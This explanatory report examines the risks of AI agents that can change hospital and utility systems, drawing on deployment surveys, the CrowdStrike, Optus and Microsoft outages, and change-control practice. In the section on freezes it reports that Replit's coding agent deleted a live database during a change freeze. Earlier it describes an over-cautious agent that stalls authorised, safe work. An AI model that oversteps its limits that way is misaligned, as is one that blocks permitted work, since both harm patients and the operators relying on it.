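# Operational caution for AI agents with write access to life-critical systems

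## Agents that can change hospital and utility systems

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that it can run commands, read the results and choose its next step until a task is finished. Software companies were the first to use agents, for writing code. By late 2026, some hospitals and utilities also use them to maintain computers, which includes tracing faults and checking or sometimes changing settings. Most of this work is routine and safe, but some of it affects machines that people's lives depend on, and an agent doing a legitimate job on those machines can hurt someone by accident.

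### One job on one server

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a hospital laboratory measures a patient's blood potassium, and the laboratory's computer sends the result as a short message to a server. The server writes the message to its disk, forwards it to the electronic health record (EHR), where doctors and nurses on the wards read it, and keeps it in a queue until the EHR confirms receipt. At two in the morning, a monitoring program reports that the disk is 94% full. An agent picks up a ticket to free some space.

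| Step | Reads or writes | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check how full the disk is and which folders are largest | Reads | Very little, though scanning a busy disk can slow the server for a while |
| List the files that running programs hold open | Reads | Nothing likely |
| Delete log files past their retention date | Writes | If the date is wrong, engineers lose the trail they need to trace a missing result |
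| Compress last month's logs | Writes | Compression writes the new copy before it removes the old one, so it can use up the last free space and stop the results |
| Delete a large folder named "old_messages" | Writes | If the folder holds results still waiting for delivery, they never reach the wards |
| Restart the forwarding program | Writes | No result reaches the wards until the program is running again, and it may fail to start |

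Restarting a program can free space on a full disk. On a Linux server, deleting a file that a program still holds open frees no space until the program closes it, so an agent that has just deleted a huge log and finds the disk as full as before may well restart the program. The restart removes no data, but it is the only step in the table that is certain to interrupt the results.

Write access is permission to change a system's data, settings or running state. The restart changes the running state, which people tend to forget when they think of write access as the power to edit files. The blast radius of a change is the set of systems and people it can affect if it fails. A failed change to an expired log can affect a few engineers, while a failed change to the forwarding program can affect every ward, the emergency department, the operating theatres and any outside clinic that receives its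 results through the same server. It is hard to tell the difference from the commands, because deleting an expired log and deleting a live queue take the same few characters.

Some mistakes can be at least partly undone. A rollback returns a system to its recorded state before the change. If the agent edited a settings file and kept the old copy, it can put the old copy back. Rolling back a whole server also removes later data. An engineer who restores the two o'clock snapshot at five o'clock recovers a deleted folder but loses every message that arrived in between. A compensating action is a later action that offsets an earlier one without restoring the exact prior state. In this case, the laboratory could resend the night's results, but the wards would get them late and some of them twice.

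An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects or adequately compensate for them with the means available. Deleting the queue is recoverable if the laboratory can resend everything, but not if the queue held the only copy. Timing also matters, because if engineers recover a potassium result at five in the morning, it is too late for a doctor who had to treat the patient without it at four.

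### Systems that control no device

A life-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, directly or through a service that depends on it. A ventilator is a direct example. The results server qualifies indirectly because doctors use the results it delivers to choose insulin doses, transfusions and antibiotics, even though an inventory of hospital equipment would probably list it under administration.

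The same goes for pharmacy, admissions and log-in systems. Imprivata's *Securing the Rise of Agentic AI in Healthcare*, a security vendor's briefing, describes how runaway automation, badly scoped bulk actions or endless retries could disrupt scheduling, pharmacy and laboratory work much as a ransomware attack would, without an attacker. Outages with other causes have already affected patients and emergency callers, which shows that care and emergency services depend on such systems.

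Utilities run a lot of operational technology (OT), meaning computers that monitor or control physical processes such as water treatment or power supply. Hospitals have some too, for instance in operating theatre ventilation. If the full disk belongs to the server that shows a water company's operators the level in a reservoir, and that server stops, the pumps may keep running but the operators can no longer see what the pumps are doing. A utility's office systems can matter just as much. Many electricity companies keep a register of customers who rely on powered medical equipment at home, and an agent told to clean up duplicate records could remove a household from the list that staff check before they cut off a supply.

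The label "life-critical" would stop being useful if it covered every computer in the building. The results server differs from the canteen's menu system in what people do while it is down and how long they can keep doing it. Laboratory staff can telephone urgent results to the wards for an hour on a quiet night, but they will struggle to do it for a whole morning.

### How far deployment has gone

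Good figures on agents with write access to life-critical systems are hard to find. Surveys cover "agentic AI" in general, which includes both agents that phone patients about appointments and agents that edit network settings.

The highest recent figure for agent use in US health care comes from a survey of 250 officials in charge of security or AI strategy. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reported for the news site Axios that 28% of their organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. A further 21% expected to deploy agents within a year, according to TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026). The polling firm Vanson Bourne conducted the survey for Imprivata, which sells access controls for such agents, so the numbers call for some care but are still worth using.

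Other surveys found lower adoption. McKinsey found in late 2025 that 19% of US health-care leaders said their organisations had implemented agentic AI and 51% were at the proof-of-concept stage, but its sample included insurers and technology firms, and the technology firms were ahead. *Beyond the pilot* (2026), by the software vendor Qventus, surveyed more than 60 senior technology leaders at medium and large health systems. Only 6% called their agents "live and proven", 34% were actively investing and 57% said they were sceptical. *Why Hospitals Are Choosing Efficiency Over 'Agentic' AI Hype in 2025* (Pennic, 2025) notes that KLAS Research, which studies the health-software market, found just one organisation using agentic AI among those it interviewed for a 2025 report.

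Part of the spread is probably growth, since the KLAS report came out about nine months before the Imprivata survey. Wording also explains part of it, because "live and proven" leaves out a hospital whose agent runs every night but has shown no financial return. The share is higher still when it includes organisations that have only budgeted for agents. Bruno, Fera and colleagues, writing for the consultancy Deloitte, reported that 61% of 100 executives worked at organisations that were building agentic AI or had secured money for it. Half of the 100 worked for health insurers.

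The best sample also does not show whether hospitals use AI agents to run their computer systems. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, estimated from the answers of 2,203 hospitals that 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. The questionnaire listed 16 uses, from note-taking to billing codes, but did not include running the hospital's own computers, so a hospital could have completed the list without reporting an agent that rewrites its network rules.

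On these figures, somewhere between one in twenty and a little over one in four larger US health organisations have some agent in live use. The share that lets an agent change IT systems is presumably smaller. Survey respondents may not know about every agent in their organisation, because 72% of the Imprivata respondents said that staff at least occasionally deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval.

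Stanford Health Care uses AI agents on a network of more than 200,000 devices. In *Stanford Health Care adopts agentic AI as 'digital teammate'*, published on the hospital's own site, Tsering (2025) wrote that agents "prepare, validate, and sometimes execute" changes to firewalls, which determine which machines may exchange data, and load balancers, which spread requests across several servers. A wrong rule in either could cut the wards off from the results server, just as a bad restart could. The hospital's network engineering manager told Tsering that the hospital uses agents partly because any network delay can affect patient care and agents find faults sooner.

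Write access to patients' records is also spreading through the vendors of electronic health record (EHR) software. *The VIBE-HI framework*, a paper on AI-built software in health care, reports that in February 2026 Oracle Health gave its clinical agent the ability to create orders. A month later Epic, the leading EHR vendor, announced a tool that lets any staff member of a health system set up agents without writing code. About half of the hospitals in the national survey use Epic, so tools for building agents may soon be common even where few people have built one.

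The evidence for utilities is thinner, but the reported figures are higher. S&P Global (2026) surveyed utilities together with oil and gas companies and found that 27% had integrated agentic AI across the whole organisation, while a further 33% used it in particular departments or projects. Across all industries, the figures were 18% and 27%. About a quarter of the AI projects that these energy companies had funded in the previous year aimed for full autonomy, with no person involved in carrying out an action, but the companies had already terminated about a third of all the past year's AI projects. Popular uses included summarising documents, forecasting demand and predicting when equipment will need maintenance, none of which requires an agent to control a pump or a breaker. The survey supports the view that energy companies want autonomous agents, but it does not measure how many agents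 can change OT.

### Where caution can sit

Preventing the agent on the results server from deleting the queue requires a safeguard in the model, in the permissions and tools around the model, or in the hospital's procedures.

The model's own judgement is the most flexible of these. A careful agent looks inside "old_messages", sees that the newest file is forty seconds old, and leaves the folder alone, even if nobody foresaw that case. But its judgement depends on what it can see, and an agent can rarely tell from a server's name that four hundred beds depend on it. Energy companies report a similar problem. Their respondents named "situational awareness" as a limitation of generative models more often than respondents in other industries did, and S&P Global suggests that details such as a grid's layout may be poorly represented in the models' training data.

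Limits on an agent's permissions and tools work even when the model judges badly. The hospital can give the agent an account that can delete files only in the log folder, or replace the delete command with one that moves files to a holding area for a week. The holding area has to be on another disk, or the move frees no space. According to Imprivata's (2026) summary of its AI guidance, the US health sector's coordinating council compares an agent with excessive access to health records to a compromised insider, and wants hospitals to verify before production that each agent has no more access than its job requires. Imprivata's chief medical officer, Sean Kelly, suggested to Axios that credentials should also limit an agent to one task for a specified time. These limits don't help when the job itself requires the dangerous permission. For example, an agent that must restart programs can still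 restart the wrong one or do it at a bad time.

Procedures bring in other people, and hospitals already apply them to skilled staff. Vanderbilt University Medical Center lets certified doctors customise its health-record system but bars them from moving their own changes into the test or live environment, and an analyst reviews the work first. The ban is a limit on permissions and the review is a procedure, and each covers for a lapse in the other. Procedures fail when people bypass them or have nowhere to rehearse. In the Imprivata survey, 37% of respondents described their way of giving agents identities and permissions as ad hoc or unapproved. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), based on a survey of more than two dozen health-system leaders, reported significant gaps in the environments where hospitals test AI.

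### Disrupting a service, or leaving the work undone

An agent that refuses to act on the results server can also cause harm. Suppose the disk has 30 gigabytes free and fills at 5 gigabytes an hour. Six hours later, at eight in the morning, the server can store no more messages, and the results stop just as the morning's blood tests come through. The agent can therefore go wrong by disrupting a service or by failing to do work that the service needs, and staff on the ward would see much the same effect. A security update poses the same problem, since installing it badly can take a system down, while leaving it out can let an attacker in.

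Let *p* be the chance that the doubtful folder holds live results and *D* the harm from deleting them. Let *q* be the chance that the disk fills before a person answers the agent's question, and *F* the harm from a full disk. Deleting the folder at once is the better choice only if *pD* is smaller than *qF*. *D* is probably larger than *F*, because a full disk delays new results, which stay at the laboratory, whereas deleting the queue loses results that the laboratory's records show as sent. If *D* is five times *F* and *p* is one in ten, the agent should delete the folder only when the chance of the disk filling before anyone replies is more than one in two.

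If an on-call engineer will answer within twenty minutes, *q* is close to zero and the agent should ask. If its question goes into a queue that staff first open at nine, the disk will have been full for an hour by the time anyone reads it. In practice, there is usually a safer option than deleting the folder or waiting. Checking the file dates lowers *p* and takes almost no effort. Deleting 40 gigabytes of expired logs, which the ticket plainly allows, gives the agent eight hours to find someone who knows what the folder is for. An agent that stops to ask permission to delete those logs is over-cautious because it delays a safe, authorised step.

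Published incidents will tend to make disruption look more common than failure to act, whether or not it is, because disruption is easier to trace. When an agent deletes a live database, as has happened, there is a record of the command and the time, and usually a customer complaint. If an agent lets a disk fill up or leaves an update uninstalled, its inaction may not appear in any report, or the report may attribute the problem to the disk.

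## Three outages that endangered people

Since mid-2024, at least three ordinary changes to computer systems have led to outages that put people in danger. A security company released a faulty configuration file, a telephone company upgraded a firewall, and Microsoft added capacity to its network. Nobody has attributed these outages to an AI agent, but agents are starting to do this kind of work. Stanford Health Care's agents already carry out some firewall changes.

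### The CrowdStrike file

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches business computers for signs of an attack. Attackers keep changing their methods, so the company regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new things to look for. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed Windows computers around the world.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the fault dated from February, when the company released a version of Falcon with a new type of detection rule. Rules of this type had 21 fields, but the code that ran them supplied only 20 values. For five months this made no difference, because every such rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never had to look up the missing value. The July file included a rule with a specific condition in that field. To check it, Falcon tried to read memory past the end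 of the list of 20 values and crashed the computer.

CrowdStrike had tested the new rule type, but all 12 automated test cases also used the wildcard. A separate program checked each new file before release. It passed the July file because it compared the file with the definition, which had 21 fields, not with the code, which supplied 20 values.

Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole machine. A similar error in a word processor would usually close only that program. Falcon also loads early when a computer starts, which helps explain why restarting the machine did not fix it. Technicians could not make the repair over the internet and needed direct access to each affected computer (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025, *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*). The change was therefore reversible,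 but only as fast as people could get from one computer to the next, which took some organisations days.

The file reached millions of computers at once because CrowdStrike did not release it in stages. A staged rollout applies a change to a small part of a system first and widens it only if nothing breaks. A few hundred crashed machines would have been enough to stop this release. CrowdStrike regards these files as configuration data, not code. Microsoft's certification programme tests each new version of Falcon with the files current at the time, so later files go out without being tested this way. Customers had little means of holding the file back. After the outage, CrowdStrike gave them more control over when and where to accept such files.

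The damage a settings file can do depends on the program that reads it, and the program that read this one could stop the whole machine. An agent, like many engineers, might well treat changing a settings file as safer than installing software.

### The effect on US hospitals

On the day of the outage, the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) reported that some hospitals were barely affected, while others delayed or cancelled procedures or diverted patients. Some were also affected indirectly because local emergency call centres had gone down.

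Tully and colleagues later measured the disruption using a method they already had for checking hospital systems from outside, part of a project to detect ransomware attacks. Every three hours, their software probed internet addresses belonging to hospitals that use Epic's health-record software and counted how many responded. Every two and a half hours, it also sent requests to the connections hospitals use to share patient records with other programs. The researchers recorded an outage when the number of responding addresses moved well outside its range for the previous two weeks, or when a record-sharing connection stopped responding.

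On 19 July, researchers detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Failures among the record-sharing connections rose from an average of six a day in the previous two weeks to 128 that day. Most of the disrupted services came back within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days.

The researchers then tried to work out what each of the 1,098 disrupted services was for, mostly by visiting its web address or reading the page's code. They judged that 239 of them, or 22%, dealt directly with patients. These included systems for viewing scans and patient records, monitoring unborn babies and sending documents with patients moving between hospitals. Another 169 kept the hospital running, for example by handling staff rotas. More than half either had no bearing on patients, such as donation pages, or could not be identified.

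CrowdStrike objected to the study, and Fierce Healthcare added the company's response to its report, *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. The study's method is open to challenge on cause. A scan can detect that a hospital's server has stopped responding, but not whether the server ran Falcon, so unrelated faults on the same day would also count. The researchers also had no confirmation from the hospitals that staff had lost the use of a system, and some hospitals may have had workarounds.

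The jump from six failures to 128 is too large to be normal day-to-day variation. It's harder to say how many of the 759 hospitals with disrupted systems had trouble because of CrowdStrike. The count could also be too low, since the scans covered mainly Epic customers and were less able to detect services in the cloud or behind a firewall. Nobody has counted the patients who were harmed.

### The Optus firewall upgrade

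Australians call 000, or Triple Zero, for an ambulance, the police or the fire service. For almost 14 hours on 18 September 2025, most emergency calls through one part of the Optus telephone network failed. The company's board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, a former director of Australia's national broadband company, and published it that December. Grahame Lynch explained Schott's findings step by step in the trade newsletter CommsDay, and the telecommunications association TelSoc republished his articles.

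Optus had asked its contractor Nokia to upgrade 18 firewalls, and the first 15 upgrades went well. The sixteenth firewall was at an exchange in South Australia. Engineers had upgraded this type six times in the programme, each time without taking any equipment out of service. This time an Optus engineer had doubts and decided to isolate the equipment first, wanting "to err on the side of caution", according to the review quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025). But isolating equipment is safe only if somebody diverts its traffic first. Optus told Nokia to lock the gateway that carried the calls and did not clearly tell it to divert them.

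Nokia could have caught the omission. The day before the work, it chose a 2022 procedure that did not automatically include a diversion, although engineers had used a newer procedure at the same exchange weeks earlier. Three reviewers checked the choice and did not notice the missing step. Nokia also rated the work as urgent and certain to have no impact, which let the work bypass a deeper engineering review. The plan did not go to the senior board that examines dangerous changes because the equipment register listed the firewall as low risk.

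Splitting the work over two nights added to the danger. Engineers were to lock the gateway on the first night and upgrade the firewall on the second. If they had done both in one night, the gateway would have been out of service for about six hours.

| Time on 18 September | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shortly after midnight | Engineers lock the gateway |
| Minutes later | An alert goes off, and Nokia puts it down to the planned work |
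| About half an hour after that | A second alert goes off. Optus asks Nokia whether the firewall work is the cause, but nobody investigates |
| After the change | Engineers check the network and miss a rise in failed calls |
| 10:13 am to 2:11 pm | Five customers tell Optus that they cannot reach 000, and call-centre staff do not pass the reports on |
| 1:31 pm | South Australia's ambulance service contacts Optus, which then tests emergency calls |
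| 1:51 pm | Optus declares a major incident |
| 2:20 pm | Nokia receives the instruction to unlock the gateway, and service returns within minutes |

The network looked healthier than it was because phones that lost the gateway soon registered with a secondary one and could still make ordinary calls. Each emergency call, however, required a fresh registration attempt. If the first gateway did not respond, the phone had to determine whether to try another gateway, another company's network or an older radio technology.

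An earlier safety measure probably made this harder. Optus had set its network to end an unanswered emergency call after 10 seconds, while other Australian companies allow 150 to 600. It had shortened the limit from 600 seconds because one model of Google phone could not reconnect to 000 after a failed call, and a quicker retry seemed likely to help. In laboratory tests, some phones that got no answer for 10 to 12 seconds began searching for a 3G network, although Australia had already shut its 3G networks down. Some of these phones reached another company's network after 40 to 60 seconds, and others never did. Optus has since restored the 600-second limit.

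Optus's monitoring also failed to show the problem because it counted emergency calls nationally, and failures in a few states barely changed the total. iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage* reported that Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, said two days after the outage that the company's readings had shown nothing abnormal after the change and that it did not specifically monitor whether emergency calls were getting through. But Schott found that the checks had shown call failures rising. Customers noticed the fault hours before Optus did, but call-centre staff were following a script about whether the caller was in immediate danger, and one customer ended up asking for advice on buying a new phone.

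People made 605 attempts to call 000 through the affected part of the network, and 150 connected, 84 by another path through Optus and 66 through a rival's network. The other 455 failed. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) reports two related deaths. Earlier counts were higher. The federal communications department's *Opening Statement* to a parliamentary committee linked three deaths to the outage, and the first reports had mentioned four, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. A linked death means that someone died after a call for help did not connect, but it does not establish that an ambulance would have arrived in time to save them.

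At 2:52 pm, Optus told the department that it had fixed the problem and that up to 10 calls might have failed. This first estimate was far too low, and the department did not learn the full extent until the following afternoon. An engineer or agent that has just reversed a bad change should be wary of reporting its effects from the first figures available.

Schott blamed carelessness and a lack of discipline in following procedure. Surfing Complexity, a software engineer's blog, disagrees, pointing out that the people who did the upgrade correctly carried out the procedure that had been selected and reviewed. It also argues that Schott failed to ask why it made sense to them at the time to classify the firewall as low risk, or to treat the alerts as a side effect of the work. The point about the procedure is a good one and matters for agents, because an agent that followed its approved instructions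 exactly would have cut off the same calls.

Schott's criticism about the alerts is more convincing. Maintenance does set off false alarms, but Optus could have checked whether these alerts were real by testing an emergency call. It did so only 13 hours later, after the ambulance service contacted it.

### The email that never reached the hotel

Microsoft 365 failed in November 2026, taking down Outlook email, Teams, SharePoint and Copilot for about 24 hours, according to *Microsoft’s Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned* (Wilkins, 2026). Banks and air traffic control also had serious outages that month. A Microsoft executive said a "latent defect" from a July update had set off a chain of network failures. *Last week's Microsoft Outlook outage...* (Sharma, 2026) describes that update as an upgrade to network capacity. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and promised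 a full report.

The defect had therefore gone unnoticed for about four months, and CrowdStrike's missing value had gone unnoticed for five. An agent that watched each system for only an hour after changing it would have missed both faults. By the time such a fault appears, the person or agent who made the change may have no reason to connect it with their work.

On Friday 13 November, during the outage, the automatic dosing system at the Hotel Ling Bao put far too much chlorine into the swimming pool. The hotel belongs to the Phantasialand theme park in Brühl, near Cologne. Its safety system emailed a warning that never arrived. The local fire department assessed 15 injured guests and took four to hospital, where one with a moderately serious injury stayed under observation.

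Microsoft's services did not control the pool and had nothing to do with the dosing fault. Wilkins goes too far in calling the poisoning "a direct result of the outage". Without the dosing fault, the missing email would have harmed nobody. Even with the fault, the email would have helped only if a member of staff had read it and cleared the pool before the guests breathed in the fumes. Public accounts do not establish how much time staff would have had.

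The evidence for the missing email is also weaker than that for the injuries. EconoTimes' *German Hotel Operator Says Chlorine Alert Failed Amid Microsoft Outage; 15 Hurt* (2026) attributes the casualty figures to the fire department and the account of the email to the hotel's operator, which has an interest in sharing the blame. The operator's account is still plausible because so much of Microsoft's email service was down. The outage probably removed a safeguard on a day when the hotel happened to need it.

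### Deaths during hospital downtime

Hospital outages can delay care, but whether patients die as a result is much harder to measure. The best study is about ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation out of its systems until it pays. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) combined a list of attacks on US hospitals with claims records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

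The researchers focused on patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, since the hospital could not have chosen them in response to it. On any given day, people still in hospital are, on average, sicker than those who have recently left, because long stays usually mean serious illness. This is true even without an attack, so simply comparing these patients with those who had gone home in the previous five weeks would be misleading. The researchers therefore measured the difference in death rates between the two groups at similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state, and calculated how much larger it was at the attacked hospitals. They repeated the comparison with hospitals that criminals attacked later.

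Neprash and colleagues found that an attack raised the in-hospital death rate of Medicare patients who were already in the hospital when it began by 1.27 to 1.40 percentage points, depending on the comparison group. The average rate was about 3.7%, so deaths rose by 34 to 38%, or roughly one extra death for every 70 to 80 of these patients. The true rise could plausibly be as low as 0.4 points or as high as 2.3. When the researchers left out two attacks that had each hit many hospitals, the rise was a little smaller and less certain.

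In an earlier draft of the paper, which covered 74 attacks between 2016 and 2021, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found no matching rise in readmissions or in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. This may be because some of the patients who died in hospital would otherwise have died soon after going home, or because the data were too noisy to show an effect.

British evidence is mixed on whether the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack increased deaths. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* reports no increase in mortality after the ransomware spread through English hospitals, though it calls mortality a crude measure of harm. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, which addresses a different question, reports a higher mortality index that year at hospitals affected by the attack. An annual index cannot separate the attack's effects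 from those of other problems at the same hospitals.

None of this work measures the effects of a short outage. Ransomware can disable many systems at once, and the attacked hospitals treated about a fifth fewer patients in the first week and took up to three weeks to recover. By contrast, the typical record-sharing connection that failed on the day of the CrowdStrike outage was down for about five hours. Neprash and colleagues compared patients whose stays extended from one to seven days into an attack, but all of them were in hospitals under attack, so the results for patients who went home after the first day don't show the effects of a one-day outage.

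The result also can't simply be scaled down to five hours, because harm probably doesn't build up evenly. The first hours could be the worst, while staff are still looking for the paper forms, or they could be nearly harmless because the wards can manage from memory and by telephone for a while. If harm did build up evenly, the rise over five hours, about 3% of a week, would be 0.04 percentage points, far too little for a study of this size to detect.

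The patients most at risk in a short outage may be those not yet admitted to hospital. A stroke patient on the way to hospital has less time to spare than most people already on a ward. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* summarises a study of cardiac arrests during a cyberattack on one hospital. Among people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at neighbouring hospitals. Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals, but they studied patients who had already been admitted.

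The research suggests that losing a hospital's systems for days can kill people. Administrators have no reliable death rate for outages of a few hours, but that is no reason to assume the rate is zero.

### What an administrator could have known

The people who made these changes differed in how much they could have found out about who depended on their systems.

Of the three operators, Optus could have found out the most in advance. Its engineers knew that the network carried emergency calls, and the company could have traced which of them passed through the gateway. But the equipment register misleadingly listed the firewall as "low risk", although isolating it could cut off 000 calls. An agent that looked up the firewall would have found the same label, and would have needed to check what traffic the gateway was carrying before accepting that a lock would have no impact.

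Optus may not have known that emergency calls would fail to reroute even though ordinary calls did. Fifteen earlier upgrades had succeeded, but the six most similar ones had not involved locking a gateway, so they offered no evidence about what would happen when someone locked one. CrowdStrike similarly relied on earlier files that had never used the 21st field. Past successes are reassuring only if they included the step about to be taken, and an agent can often check that in the logs.

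CrowdStrike could not have known which of its customers' computers displayed scans or monitored unborn babies. Only the hospitals could have made such a list and kept it up to date. But the company must have known that its customers included hospitals and emergency services, that its software could crash a whole machine, and that technicians might then have to repair each one by hand. That was reason enough to send the file to a few computers first.

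Microsoft could not realistically have discovered that a hotel near Cologne sent its chlorine alarm through Outlook, but it could have expected that someone did something similar. Outlook has hundreds of millions of users, so if even one in a million relied on email for a safety warning, that would be hundreds of people or organisations. The operator of a service that large should assume that some people's lives depend on it, even if it doesn't know who they are.

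In Brühl, the hotel could have seen the danger more easily than Microsoft. It could have found out that the warning was sent by email, which can fail for many reasons besides a global outage, such as a full inbox or an employee being on holiday. A poolside siren that sounded if nobody acknowledged the message within a few minutes would have worked even while Microsoft's service was down.

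## Change control, freezes and the 2025 guidance on AI in industrial systems

The engineers who cut off Optus's emergency calls were working from a plan that three people had reviewed. Such reviews are part of change control, the procedure most hospitals, utilities and telephone companies use to assess, approve, schedule, carry out and check changes. They designed it for people, who make a handful of changes a night and know things about the site that nobody has written down. An agent with write access works much faster and may know none of those things.

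### The steps of a planned change

Suppose the hospital wants a new version of the forwarding program on its results server. An engineer writes a change request stating what will change, why, when and who will do the work. To assess the impact, she lists the systems that exchange data with the server and asks the people who run them what an interruption would do. The laboratory manager might mention that the blood bank's results go through the same program, although the network diagram shows a separate link.

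Somebody else has to approve the request. A colleague's approval may be enough for a minor change, but a change that could affect every ward may go to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists that meets perhaps once a week. Staff then schedule the approved change for a maintenance window, a period when an interruption would do the least harm and the people who could repair it are available. For the results server, that might be 3 a.m. on a Tuesday, provided the supplier's engineer can be reached by phone.

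The request also needs a rollback plan that somebody has tried. Reinstalling the old version will fail if the new version has already converted the queue to a format that the old one cannot read. On the night, the team could stage the rollout by sending one outside clinic's results through the new version first and moving the wards over only when those results arrive. Afterwards the team checks that a test result reaches a screen on a ward, which is better evidence than a green light beside the program's name. Another check a few days later can catch slower faults, such as a queue that grows a little every night.

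NIST, the US standards institute, includes some of these steps in its catalogue of security controls. According to CSF Tools' *CM-3*, an online copy of one entry, organisations with moderate- or high-risk systems, including OT, should test and document a change before finalising it. A related control, copied in *CM-3 Configuration Change Control*, uses software to block every change until the designated people approve it. This suits agents well because the block holds even if the agent misreads its instructions.

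### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Most IT departments sort changes into three types. A standard change, such as deleting log files past their retention date, is familiar and low-risk, so a manager approves the procedure once and staff repeat it without asking again. A normal change, such as the new forwarding program, needs its own assessment and approval. An emergency change restores a failing service or closes a security hole that attackers are already using. One or two senior people can approve it by telephone, and staff complete the paperwork afterwards.

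Standard changes are the natural place to start with agents, because the organisation has already decided what the agent may do. The danger is that a change will be put in the wrong category, as happened when Nokia rated the Optus work "no impact". The right category can also depend on the time of day. Restarting the forwarding program at three in the morning could be a standard change if the laboratory has done it every month for years, but at nine it would interrupt the morning's blood tests. An advance approval should therefore name the server, the permitted hours and the number of restarts allowed in a night, all of which an agent can check.

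Emergency changes need more care, because an agent that may declare its own emergencies can bypass every other rule. A nearly full disk that will stop the results by eight in the morning is a real emergency, but the engineer on call should decide that. For nights when nobody answers, the hospital can approve a few reversible measures in advance, such as moving old logs to another disk.

### What a freeze is for

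A change freeze is a period in which staff may not change live systems except in an emergency. Hospitals typically declare one when they switch to a new health-record system, move into a new building or have few engineers on duty over a holiday. Utilities tend to do so during heatwaves, cold spells and storms, when demand is high or the network is already damaged. A freeze may cover the whole organisation or only the systems involved in the event.

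The main purpose of a change freeze is to avoid a failure when people most need the service and the fewest staff are free to repair it. A freeze also makes faults easier to trace. If a new health-record system malfunctions two days after launch, engineers can rule out a network upgrade the night before as the cause.

Policies on exceptions differ, but the person who wants an exception should not be the one who grants it. In a hospital, a senior manager such as the chief information officer usually decides, ideally with the agreement of someone who runs the affected clinical service. In a power company, control room operators can normally refuse work that managers have approved, because the operators know the state of the grid that day. Whoever decides has to judge whether waiting is more dangerous than the change.

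Freezes do little about changes that come from outside, such as CrowdStrike's file, or about older defects, such as the one behind Microsoft's November outage. They also depend on enforcement. In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze. A hospital can enforce a freeze more reliably by making the agent's access read-only for the period than by adding a line to its instructions.

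### Do approval boards prevent failures?

The best-known evidence on change control comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams. *Streamlining change approval* summarises DORA's 2019 finding that teams needing approval from an outside board or senior manager delivered software more slowly. DORA found no evidence that these teams had fewer failed changes. It recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with automated tests and monitoring to catch what the colleague misses.

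Earlier surveys, from 2014 to 2017, gave a similar result. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book based on them, found that outside approval was correlated with slower releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the rate of failed changes. Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing changes, quotes the book in *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*.

These correlations cannot settle whether boards work. Octopus Deploy notes that some companies set up a board after a run of failed releases. If that is common, boards will be concentrated in companies with fragile systems, and they could prevent failures yet show no correlation with the failure rate. The surveys also cover software delivery in general, where a bad release is often a minor problem that a team can reverse within minutes.

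Britain's financial regulator reviewed about a million changes and found that boards approved more than 90% of the major ones they considered, according to a passage quoted on the engineering site sysdesign-wiki. Some firms' boards rejected no changes in 2019. These figures suggest that boards seldom find a reason to refuse a request once it reaches them. They don't prove that boards filter out nothing, as the site claims, because engineers may repair or drop a weak request when they know they will have to defend it.

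*The New Change Management*, from the analyst firm Forrester, is more favourable to change control as a whole. It found that effective change management was associated with much better availability, but that sending every change to a board was not. DORA also advises teams to give high-risk changes extra scrutiny. Both are consistent with a board that concentrates on the few changes that could stop a whole hospital and leaves routine matters, such as expired logs, to others.

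### Bigger batches after a delay

DORA found that heavy approval processes led to larger batches of changes, which were associated with higher failure rates. Its research did not measure freezes, but the same argument applies to them because teams that release less often put more changes into each release.

Arithmetic explains part of that result. Suppose ten changes each have an independent 2% chance of failing. If a team releases them one at a time, 2% of its releases fail on average. If it releases all ten together, the chance that the release fails is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The failure rate per release is about nine times as high, but the expected number of faulty changes is 0.2 in both cases.

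If a release containing ten changes fails, engineers have ten possible causes to check instead of one, and rolling it back also removes nine changes that may have been fine, perhaps including an urgent security fix. A freeze creates the same problem if everyone's postponed work goes live on the first morning after it ends. Spreading the backlog over several days avoids most of the problem. Agents could easily make it worse, since an agent with forty updates waiting could install them all in the first ten minutes.

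### Systems that nobody can test in full

Operators of hospitals and power grids can reasonably object that DORA's alternative to the board is harder for them to use. It depends on automated tests and on catching a bad release quickly, and both are easiest for a company that can copy its whole system and reverse a release in minutes. A hospital cannot copy every analyser, pump and ward routine, and a grid company cannot black out a city to test its restart plan.

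In 2008 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US power grid, created exceptions to its security rules for old equipment that could not meet them, so that utilities would not have to scrap it early (FERC, *Virtualization Reliability Standards*, 2026).

If tests cannot show that a change is safe, its timing matters more. A 2% chance of losing the results server for three hours is tolerable on a quiet night and much worse on the first Monday of a bad flu season. The freeze moves the change to a night when a failure would do less harm, though the chance of failure stays the same.

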